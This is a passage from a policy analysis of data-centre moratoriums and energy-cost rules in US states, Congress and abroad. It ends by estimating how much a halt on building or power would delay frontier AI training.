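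Hochul described the pause as lasting up to a year, but the order contains no such limit, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) noted the day she signed it. The freeze ends when the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, submits a final environmental impact statement on the data-centre industry, after taking public comments and holding a hearing. That may take more than a year, since the legislature allowed 18 months for a similar study and Davis Polk told clients with incomplete applications to expect an indefinite wait.

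In the order, Hochul argued that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large users need. She noted that by May data-centre developers had asked the state's grid operator for nearly 12 GW of connections, more than 8 GW of it in 2025. Her press release, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* (WebWire), said data centres threatened to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty". The study will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities.

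The press release mentions AI as the cause of the growing demand and in a list of the governor's other initiatives, which includes a law on AI companions. AI is not a reason for the pause or a subject of the study. Hochul also promised to lift the moratorium once the state had settled its standards and to let new projects go ahead if they complied.

The order's immediate effect is limited. The New York–New Jersey market had 657 MW of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to industry figures cited by Inside Climate News. New York had four very large sites running and 39 applications pending. The order might delay a $19.4 billion campus in Genesee County, in the west of the state. A Hochul aide expected the order to affect any project there that still needed a discretionary permit, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data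 center moratorium executive order* (2026).

*New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on 2 December that a data-centre law was on its way to the governor. This is almost certainly the June bill, because the legislature adjourned for the year after passing it and bills in New York often reach the governor months later. If she signs it in December 2026, its freeze on sites of 20 MW or more will last until December 2027, five months after she expected to lift her own freeze. She could also negotiate changes first, as she did with the state's AI safety law.

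### New York's separate law on AI safety

Hochul signed that law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, seven months before the data-centre order (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), the developers of the largest models must publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, and assess catastrophic risks every quarter.

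The original version of New York's AI bill would have banned companies from releasing unsafe models. Governor Hochul changed it so that they only have to give a warning in their safety plans (Edwards, 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). In September 2026 she said the state was considering "kill switches", which would let companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency.

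New York has stopped some data-centre construction because of electricity bills and water use, while its law on catastrophic AI risk, the RAISE Act, mostly requires companies to disclose information. The construction freeze is not necessarily the stronger restraint on AI, because it is temporary and a company can avoid it by building in another state. The RAISE Act is permanent and covers large AI companies that operate in New York, wherever they train their models. Its requirements are weaker, but they apply to the companies that worry safety campaigners.

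### Pennsylvania's conditions and other states' choices

Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors could copy Hochul's approach. Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat running for re-election, issued an order in August but did not halt construction. He had offered developers faster permits and championed a $20 billion Amazon investment in at least two campuses. He said he changed his mind after listening to people in places like Archbald, a small town with six data-centre campuses under construction.

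He promoted the new rules as the "strictest guardrails in the nation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Residents told the newspaper they worried about electricity bills, water, property values, noise and pollution. His earlier plan would have made data centres supply their own energy, which risks turbine pollution like that in Memphis.

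Shapiro had strong reasons both to restrict data centres and to avoid halting them. A Quinnipiac poll in July found that 56% of Pennsylvania voters approved of him but only 24% approved of his handling of data centres. However, the state also had more than 100 proposed projects, so a halt would have cost it far more than New York's order was likely to cost New York. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had also supported data centres, but she went further than he did by calling for a temporary pause on all new development.

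New Jersey also changed who pays without restricting construction. In July Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three laws, one creating a separate process for setting data centres' electricity rates, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who wanted New York to do more. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both belong to PJM, the grid with the best evidence for the cost argument. In June Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, signed a three-year moratorium on new sales tax breaks for data centres, which makes building more expensive but doesn't forbid it.

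Maine nearly acted before New York. In April its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large projects, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that Mills supported a temporary moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project already under way at a former mill in the town of Jay. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that legislators in at least a dozen more states had proposed moratoriums by June.

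### Counties, cities and towns

Local governments have acted more quickly. CoStar News, a property news service, reported in *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development* (2026) that more than 150 American cities, towns and counties were considering their own restrictions by 14 July 2026. Fewer had a moratorium in force, because the count includes places that were only debating a restriction. One county in Maryland adopted a two-year moratorium that month, twice as long as Hochul's planned pause, and several towns in Maine voted for moratoriums in November after the state's own moratorium had failed.

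A town can also delay a project without banning it. After months of public protest, the planning board in Orangetown, New York, voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review of DataBank's expansion, which Hochul's order did not cover.

Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund, which supported the order, told Inside Climate News that separate local rules could shift construction from one town to another. She wanted statewide standards, particularly for clean energy. Legislators in Georgia introduced a bill that would stop all local governments in the state from permitting data centres until December 2028.

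The law pushes local officials towards environmental reasons. A planning board deals with noise, traffic, water and land use, and it would usually have no legal basis for refusing a building because a company might train a dangerous model inside it. An environmental regulator has similar limits. A board member who feared AI would still have to justify a refusal on grounds such as noise or water. The official reasons for a restriction are therefore good evidence of what it can require of a developer, but weaker evidence of all the reasons people wanted it.

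### Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because the government was concerned about land, power and its climate targets. The island is small and densely populated, and it generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. Data centres were using about 7% of that electricity by 2020. The pause lasted until January 2022 and ended with a competition for a small amount of new capacity.

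Bidders had to show that their sites would be very efficient, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of no more than 1.3. PUE is the total power a site draws divided by the power its computers use, so a site with 10 MW of computers could use no more than 3 MW for cooling and other overhead. In 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to four bidders: Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between the developer AirTrunk and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The following year it announced plans for at least 300 MW more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition.

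Building resumed after Singapore's pause, but the government now decides how much. The data-centre capacity it awarded in 2023 was small compared with the 1.4 GW the country already had. Developers meanwhile built heavily across the border in Johor, Malaysia, so the pause probably moved a good deal of construction instead of preventing it.

Ireland restricted new data-centre connections without passing a moratorium. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and much of that demand was around Dublin, where the grid was short of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge each application by its location, its ability to generate its own power and its willingness to use less when supplies were tight. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission system, then signalled that new connections around Dublin were unlikely before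 2028. The regulator's main concern was a reliable electricity supply, and climate was secondary.

Some developers planned their own gas-fired power stations to avoid relying on the grid, which worked against Ireland's climate targets. The regulator replaced the arrangement in December 2025. New data centres can apply to connect, but they must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches their demand. After a transition period, they must also match 80% of their annual electricity use with new renewable power generated in Ireland. Data centres take years to plan and build, so it is too early to tell how much construction the new rules will allow.

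The Dutch restrictions began in July 2019, when Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres for a year because the sites were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. When the freeze ended, the two authorities allowed building again in designated areas, with limits on total power and rules on efficiency.

The Dutch government restricted the largest data centres nationwide after Meta planned an enormous campus on farmland near Zeewolde. It thought such sites used too much renewable electricity for the benefit they brought to the country. In February 2022 it announced a nine-month ban on new sites that covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 MW, and Meta abandoned its project that year. The government then made the restriction permanent everywhere except two areas in the north, where Google and Microsoft already had large sites. Of the three places,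 only the Netherlands kept a ban on the largest sites after its temporary pause ended, though companies can still apply in the exempt areas.

### European rules that measure energy use

The European Union has passed two laws that require companies to report energy use. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, owners of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report figures such as electricity and water use, waste heat and the share of renewable power. The first reports were due in September 2024, and owners must now report every May. The EU publishes totals but keeps individual sites' figures confidential, so the reports are more useful to policymakers than to neighbours who want to know how much one site uses.

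The directive also requires sites above 1 MW to use their waste heat, for example by warming nearby homes, unless they can show that this isn't technically or economically feasible. This requirement could affect where companies build and how much they spend, but it doesn't limit their electricity use.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models rather than buildings. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must record each model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. If they don't know the figure, they can estimate it from the compute used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Developers must give the documentation to regulators who ask for it, but don't have to publish it. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine companies from August 2026 for missing documentation,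 but not for high energy consumption.

The EU AI Act sets stricter duties for the most powerful models, including testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. Only the compute figure triggers these duties. The EU could in principle have used energy consumption as a second trigger, but improving hardware would make it a poor one.

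At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with more than 90 members, including governments, research groups and technology companies. The members work on common ways of measuring AI's environmental impact and on more efficient AI. Membership is voluntary and does not commit members to building less.

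France, which hosted the summit, treated its clean electricity as a reason to build more rather than slow down. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres, and promoted the country's low-carbon nuclear power as an advantage.

The EU's reporting duties and the Paris coalition do not restrain AI, but they could make later restraint easier, because a government needs reliable figures to cap electricity use, charge for it or enforce an efficiency standard. New York State will have to collect similar information in its study before it can set its standards.

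### What ended each restriction

Governments have usually replaced halts on data centres with conditions. The halts outside New York gave them time to decide what a data centre must provide, and New York's order explicitly has the same purpose.

| Place | Main grounds | What ended or will end the halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, governor's order | Bills, grid, water, noise | A finished environmental study | Promised state standards |
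| Singapore, 2019–2022 | Electricity, land, climate | A new selection process | Small allocations to efficient sites |
| Dublin area, from 2021 | Secure electricity supply | New connection rules in December 2025 | Sites must match their demand with generation or storage |
| Amsterdam area, 2019–2020 | Land, grid capacity | New planning rules | Building in designated areas, with power limits |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Renewable electricity, land | A permanent location rule | Largest sites in two areas only |

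None of these endings depended on the safety tests that the 2023 and 2025 petitions called for. New York officials are using the pause to work on electricity, water and noise issues, and it will end early if they finish before the deadline.

Conditions on power can still raise costs and delay a project for years, but the richest companies can bear them most easily. Microsoft won part of Singapore's first allocation. In Ireland, a developer must pay for power plants or batteries as well as computers, a requirement more likely to stop a small operator than a frontier AI company.

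## What has Washington proposed, and which argument does each proposal rest on?

In 2026 Congress considered two responses to the anger over data centres. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction until the country has laws on AI. A much larger bipartisan group wanted companies to keep building and pay for the power themselves. In December President Trump signed a law that takes the second approach and makes it easier to build power lines and gas pipelines.

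### What the moratorium bill would do

New York, Singapore and the Netherlands paused data centres over electricity, land or water. Sanders gave mostly different reasons for his U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill has sixteen "findings", the facts a sponsor sets out to justify a bill, and fifteen of them are about AI itself. Six cite business leaders who expect AI to replace workers, such as Jim Farley of Ford, who thinks half of American white-collar jobs will disappear within a decade. Another gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Six more record calls for regulation or a pause, including extracts from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter and 2025 statement.

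The remaining finding is about Meta's campus in Louisiana, which Sanders expects to use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. No finding mentions household bills, water or air pollution.

The findings show that many powerful people in the industry are worried, or say they are, but they are weaker evidence that the worries are correct. Sanders cites forecasts but no studies, and several of the forecasters sell AI and benefit when it sounds powerful.

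Sanders also defined a data centre differently from New York's legislators, who never mentioned AI. His bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its size. It also covers any site with a peak demand above 20 MW that either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or uses liquid cooling. These features identify AI sites fairly well. A big web-hosting company with ordinary racks and fans could keep building under this bill, but not under New York's. The definition would probably cover some scientific supercomputers too, because they often use liquid cooling.

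Adjacent buildings with the same owner count as one site, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by dividing a campus into 19 MW blocks. But Sanders left "at scale" undefined, so a court might have to decide whether the ban applies to a small firm running a chatbot on a few racks.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. New York's legislature exempted projects already under construction, but Sanders did not, so Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, Meta's in Louisiana and the other giant sites due in 2028 would stop at whatever size they had reached. Existing sites could keep running, and companies could train any model in them. The effect on these sites would also depend on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill does not define either. If it includes replacing old chips with more efficient ones, companies could add very little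 compute. If it covers only buildings and power supply, they could add more every year as hardware improved.

The Secretary of Energy would enforce the ban with subpoenas, inspections and the threat of withholding future permits. The bill sets no fines.

### How the ban would end

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

| Condition | Argument behind it |
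|---|---|
| Federal officials review and approve AI products before release | Safety, along with privacy and civil rights |
| Workers share the gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses | Jobs |
| New data centres do not raise anyone's electricity or other utility bills | Cost |
| New data centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environment |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a site | Local control |
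| New data centres get no public subsidy and create union jobs | Cost and jobs |

Sanders groups the last four together, making three conditions in all. The new laws would also have to state explicitly that the moratorium was over.

Even if every proposed site ran on its own solar panels and paid for every cable, the moratorium in Sanders's bill would continue until federal officials were approving AI products and the public was sharing in the profits. The bill therefore avoids the main weakness of the environmental and cost arguments for slowing AI, which is that companies can fix the problem and carry on. But its conditions are extremely broad. Preventing AI from displacing workers is an enormous project, and people could argue for decades about whether a law "ensures" it. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law before the conditions were met, once voters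 were happier about their electricity bills.

The safety condition also has a gap. Officials would judge whether a product was "safe and effective", a phrase from American drug law, before its release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. Amodei's main reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which happens inside companies, often before they release a model.

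During the ban, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre. The reports would cover eleven kinds of information, including water use, greenhouse gases, air quality at the site's boundary, noise, wages and subsidies. None concerns the models a site trains, how much compute it uses or any incident involving AI. Sanders justified the bill with warnings about AI, but almost all the information in the reports would relate to the environmental and cost arguments.

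Sanders paired the halt with a ban on exporting chips, computers, networking equipment or storage for AI use to any country without comparable laws. This would make it harder for American companies to avoid the moratorium by building overseas. But the United States hasn't itself passed the laws it would require of others, and probably no country has rules that cover all of product approval, shared profits, electricity bills, climate and union jobs. The ban would therefore probably apply at first to every country, including allies such as Britain and Japan. It would affect China less, because China makes its own AI chips.

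### One bill, sold in two ways

Supporters first presented the bill as an AI safety measure. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release issued by Sen. Sanders's office on 25 March, promised "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. That overstates the bill, which would stop construction but let development continue in existing buildings. The release also promised that the export ban would stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Ocasio-Cortez cited the "existential harm AI poses to our society", along with deepfakes, surveillance by immigration agents and higher electricity bills.

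The description had changed a little by 24 June, when Rep. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version. In March, the list of things that unsafe AI might threaten ended with "the future of humanity". Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) ended the same list with "long-term economic and social stability". The office described a temporary ban on building data centres and no longer mentioned a pause in AI development, but it kept her remark about existential harm.

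On 17 November the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted members of Congress outside the Capitol to call for the same bill. Chellie Pingree of Maine complained that data centres were raising costs, "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water", according to Times Republican. Her quoted remarks do not mention that the bill would require federal approval of AI products. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, accused the White House of being "asleep at the switch" about AI. The story quotes only a few sentences from each speaker, so they may have said more about AI.

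This probably reflected the audience more than a plan. Food & Water Watch campaigns on water and energy, and opponents of data centres usually give pollsters the same reasons. The difference would matter if the bill came close to passing. A legislator who had backed it because of electricity costs might accept a compromise that dealt with those costs, and readily give up the safety condition.

### The company pledge and the Ratepayer Protection Act

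Trump had responded to the same anger three weeks before Sanders. He invited the big technology companies to the White House because, he said, they "need some PR help" with people who expect data centres to raise electricity prices. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to build or buy new power generation for their data centres and to pay for grid improvements. The companies announced this Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March (a ratepayer is anyone who pays an electricity bill). According to *Expressing the sense of Congress that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Congress.wiki, 2026), they also agreed to pay for generating and delivery capacity whether or not they used it. That would protect households from the cost of capacity built for a data centre that opened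 late or never, but nobody could force a company to keep the promise.

In June Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (U.S. House, 2026) to write the pledge's principles into law. Under the bill, the price a utility charges a large customer should recover the "full, incremental cost" of any new power plant, transmission line or local equipment needed to serve that customer. Castor argued for it in terms of family budgets, telling colleagues that electricity bills had risen by more than 18% in a year and a half (Rep. Castor's office, *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, 2026).

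Incremental cost is the extra cost that one customer causes. In the earlier example, a utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year to serve a data centre buying 1 TWh. With incremental pricing, the data centre pays that whole sum, or 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone else still pays 10 cents instead of 10.9.

States set the retail price of electricity, and the bill would only require each state's regulator to consider this rule, though sponsors often described the bill as if it would impose it. The regulator could then reject the rule, and a state with a similar policy could be exempt, as E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill* explained. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way, because more and more states were creating separate prices for very large customers, according to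 *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

The standard would also miss part of the problem in PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, where forecasts of data-centre demand raise the auction price paid to old power plants as well as new ones. Higher payments to old plants aren't upgrades, so the Ratepayer Protection Act probably wouldn't charge data centres for them.

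In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centres. The earlier text had applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 MW or more, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, which also reported that Google and Microsoft supported the bill. Both had already signed the pledge, so the bill would require little of them beyond what they had promised. The committee approved it 52 to 0, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 in September.

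The Senate then blocked the bill twice. On 17 September Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, failed to win quick passage (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*, 2026). Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to end debate. On 30 September this one got 57 votes, only four of them from Democrats (Boudreaux, *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, 2026). Other Democrats argued that it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, 2026) and dismissed it as little more than campaign messaging (National Journal, *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain*, 2026).

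The Democrats are right that the legislation is weak, and its weakness helps to explain the size of the House vote. Members could tell angry voters that they had acted on electricity bills without forcing any state, utility or technology company to do much.

Some Democrats proposed stronger rules on who pays. Paul Tonko of New York wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, to make data centres pay for the local transmission upgrades they need. Grid operators would also keep a separate queue for data centres and give priority to those that brought their own generation and batteries, limited pollution and created good jobs, according to his office's *Power for the People Fact Sheet*. The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), from Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had proposed putting household customers first. Tonko's queue borrows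 from the environmental argument, but his bill would still let through the data centres with the best power arrangements, whatever they compute.

### Comparing support in Congress

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House moratorium with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Sanders introduced the Senate version alone.

| Measure | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | 10 sponsors at introduction | 1 sponsor at introduction | Not passed |
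| Ratepayer Protection Act | 417–3 | 57–43, with 60 needed | Blocked |
| Permitting law signed in December | 249–176 | Passed with 62 in favour | Law |

Comparing 10 with 417 exaggerates the difference in support, because members have to take a side in a vote but can ignore a bill that needs sponsors. The Ratepayer Protection Act had only two sponsors when Evans and Castor introduced it. More members may have sponsored the moratorium bill since June.

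Members' responses when asked about a moratorium are better evidence. In March most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, surprised colleagues by endorsing one in late June, during a debate on the milder energy bills. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries told POLITICO that this was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment". Siegel and Portuondo (2026), who reported his comment in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, thought the idea was still politically "radioactive".

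### The law that makes data centres pay and speeds them up

The payment approach became law as part of a much bigger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which changes how federal agencies approve energy and infrastructure projects. Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

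The law shortens approval times for solar farms, power lines, and oil and gas pipelines. It also narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits and makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit. Although most of its text is about other things, Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, called it "very much a data center bill" because a power shortage is the biggest obstacle to getting AI data centres running.

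BAAJA also has a payment rule, and unlike the Ratepayer Protection Act it is partly compulsory. Utilities must charge data centres more for transmission and use the extra money to lower what other customers pay. States can choose whether to adopt a further set of protections, called the Ratepayer Protection Floor. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centres could pay $55 billion for transmission, $35 billion more than they otherwise might. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the new rules more broadly, saying that anyone developing a data centre has "got to develop power to supply it", according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

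An extra $35 billion is a lot of money for households, but it is less than 9% of what the largest technology companies invested in 2025 alone. A charge of that size is unlikely to make them build much less, especially when the same law may get them power sooner.

The law would also save households money, though slowly. Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, modelled its main provisions for the research firm Rhodium Group. They found that it would cut the average household's electricity bill by $41 to $66 in 2035. That saving includes the effects of cheaper transmission and gas as well as the rules on data centres. By comparison, higher capacity charges in PJM could already be costing a household there about $144 a year. Kolus and colleagues expect data centres to cause 61 to 70% of the growth in electricity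 demand by 2035, so the rule against shifting costs should matter more each year.

The law divided people who had joined in criticising data centres. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, praised it as a "whack against an industry run amok". Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon agreed that data centres should pay their fair share, but voted against advancing the bill because he thought it would make gas-powered data centres easier to build (Greenwood, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, 2026). Sanders also voted no. Among climate groups, Earthjustice Action condemned the law for fast-tracking "dirty data centers", while Evergreen Action defended it in *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026).

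In the House, 46 Democrats voted for the permitting reform bill and 165 against, and the party's leaders objected that it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", which requires environmental reviews, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Speeches against data centres usually make the cost and environmental arguments together, but here the first was a reason to vote for the bill and the second a reason to vote against it. The bill passed on the cost argument, with help from supporters of clean energy who wanted the power lines.

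### The administration's position

Trump's policy fits these results closely. He wants data centres built quickly, regards AI as critical to the economy and national security, and treats household bills as the political problem to solve. His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed with Burgum and said he would not help to "hand the lead in AI to China".

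Sanders's export ban only partly answers this objection. It would stop American hardware from supplying rival projects, but the halt on building would apply to American companies at once, while Chinese companies could keep using the chips they already have and chips made in China. The bill's findings cite Hassabis and Amodei as supporters of slowing down, but both made their support conditional on other countries doing the same, and the bill's halt has no such condition.

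The administration has also pressed regulators on costs. In June FERC ordered regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centres, though it stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. In October the Energy Department made a rare filing at FERC about PJM, seeking a way to track continuously whether each project opens, shrinks, runs late or disappears, so that the customers responsible for new power plants would pay for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Such tracking would address the forecasting problem that the Ratepayer Protection Act mostly leaves alone.

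The administration has preferred voluntary commitments on AI itself, such as September's safety accord. In March it also asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the largest models, would be an obvious target. A state pause on data-centre permits might well survive, because its stated grounds are electricity, water and air, which makes it harder to call an AI law. If Congress agreed to the request, complaints about electricity use could become one of the few grounds on which a state could still hinder an AI company.

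### What the midterms change

Democrats won the House by a landslide and will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Unfinished bills expire when the old Congress ends, so supporters of the moratorium and the Ratepayer Protection Act will have to reintroduce them.

The moratorium's supporters will be in better positions in the next Congress. Pallone is in line to chair the committee that handles energy, and McGovern to chair the House Rules Committee, which decides which bills reach the floor and on what terms. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. They could give the moratorium hearings, and perhaps a vote, which Republican chairs had no reason to do. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, may also have become more open to the moratorium since July, because many of his incoming members campaigned against data centres.

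None of this gives the moratorium a route into law before 2029. Trump remains president until then and would almost certainly veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The bill would first need 60 votes in the Senate, where some Democrats, including Fetterman, oppose it. Republicans also passed BAAJA while they still had the votes. Blum reported that any version of it was thought less likely to pass under Democratic control. Repealing it would also need Trump's signature.

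Stricter payment rules are more likely to pass, because Democrats complained that the Ratepayer Protection Act was too weak and most Republicans have already voted for its principle. Trump could sign such a bill as an improvement on his own pledge. It would make data centres more expensive to build, but it wouldn't limit how many of them companies build or what they train there.

The federal debate over data centres is now largely about who pays for power, and it has not led to restraint on AI. BAAJA settles part of the payment question and should help AI companies build faster. The one measure that would stop them from building rests mainly on fear of AI and started with ten sponsors in the House. The cost argument could still lead to restraint if charging the companies fails to work. Kolus and colleagues estimated the savings for 2035, long after the 2028 election. If household bills are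 still rising at that election, voters may decide that making data centres pay was not enough and support a moratorium bill.

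## Would limits on building or power slow frontier AI?

A national halt on building AI data centres would almost certainly slow frontier AI. Reasonable estimates of the delay from a two-year halt range from a few months to several years, mainly because they use different assumptions about how much AI progress depends on more computing power. Weaker measures, such as a moratorium in one state or a rule about clean electricity, would probably delay it very little.

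Safety campaigners also want to know that nobody is cheating. Limits on power might help with that, because a large AI site is very hard to hide. This would make limits that voters had supported because of bills or pollution much more useful to campaigners.

### The compute that companies already have

Both Sanders's bill and New York's pause would let existing data centres keep running, and the largest could support much bigger training runs than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 GW of AI chips could do about 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. At that rate, a 1 GW site could do ten times Grok 4's compute in the same time, and Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are already about that big. Developers seldom disclose the compute behind new models, so they may already have done some of these larger runs.

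A developer could also move chips from other work into its next big training run, because final runs take only a minority of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If its final runs took a quarter of the research money, they cost about $1 billion. Moving half of the inference compute into them would have made them about 2.3 times bigger.

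A company can do that only once, and it would have to turn customers away. But it could also rent other companies' chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers' combined share at probably under half. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In a shortage, the leading developers could outbid most smaller firms for such capacity.

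A construction halt would therefore tend to restrict everyday uses of AI before it slowed frontier training. People who worry about bills or pollution might not mind which was affected first, but it would matter a great deal to safety campaigners, who want frontier training slowed first.

### Two years without more power

The formula for the power a training run needs also gives the growth in compute that a developer can manage:

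growth in compute = growth in power × growth in efficiency × growth in run length

A developer that can't get any more power can still increase its compute by using more efficient hardware and running it for longer. On EPRI's assumptions, hardware becomes 33 to 52% more efficient each year and runs get 10 to 20% longer, so compute would grow by a factor of about 1.5 (1.33 × 1.10) to 1.8 (1.52 × 1.20) a year. If the law also stops the developer from replacing its chips, its compute can grow only through longer runs.

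| | Training compute, growth per year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2018 | 4.2 times | about 18 times |
| No more power, new chips allowed | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| No more power, no new chips | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times |

If new chips were allowed, the developer would need five to seven and a half years to reach the eighteenfold increase that the trend delivers in two. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a developer would probably replace its chips in stages and grow more slowly than the table suggests.

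The comparison may overstate the moratorium's effect, because the trend may not have continued anyway. The largest individual sites have been supporting growth a little below 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that new data centres and chip factories now take so long to build that growth will slow without any new law. Only delay beyond that slowdown would be due to a moratorium.

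Each year, better methods and data also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and newer estimates of this saving are higher than the threefold that EPRI used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety group, gives an estimate of 60 times, though the median of the same data is about 16.

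Researchers multiply the two kinds of progress together and call the result "effective compute". At tenfold software progress, the trend gives 42 times more effective compute each year, and a developer without more power still gets 15 to 18 times more. The delay is the extra time that developer needs to reach the level it would otherwise have reached after two years:

| Software progress per year | Delay if new chips are allowed | Delay if they are not |
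|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 to 24 months | 34 to 41 months |
| 10 times | 7 to 9 months | 12 to 13 months |
| 50 times | 4 to 6 months | 7 to 8 months |

A developer that also moved half of its inference compute into the final run, as in the Anthropic example, would shorten the delay by three or four months. With tenfold software progress, the delay would fall to between three and six months.

The two delay columns differ greatly, so it matters that Sanders's bill bans "upgrading" without defining the word. Upgrading is also the hardest part of the ban to enforce. A satellite can photograph a new building, but swapping old chips for more efficient ones may not change anything visible from outside.

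### Does better software depend on more computers?

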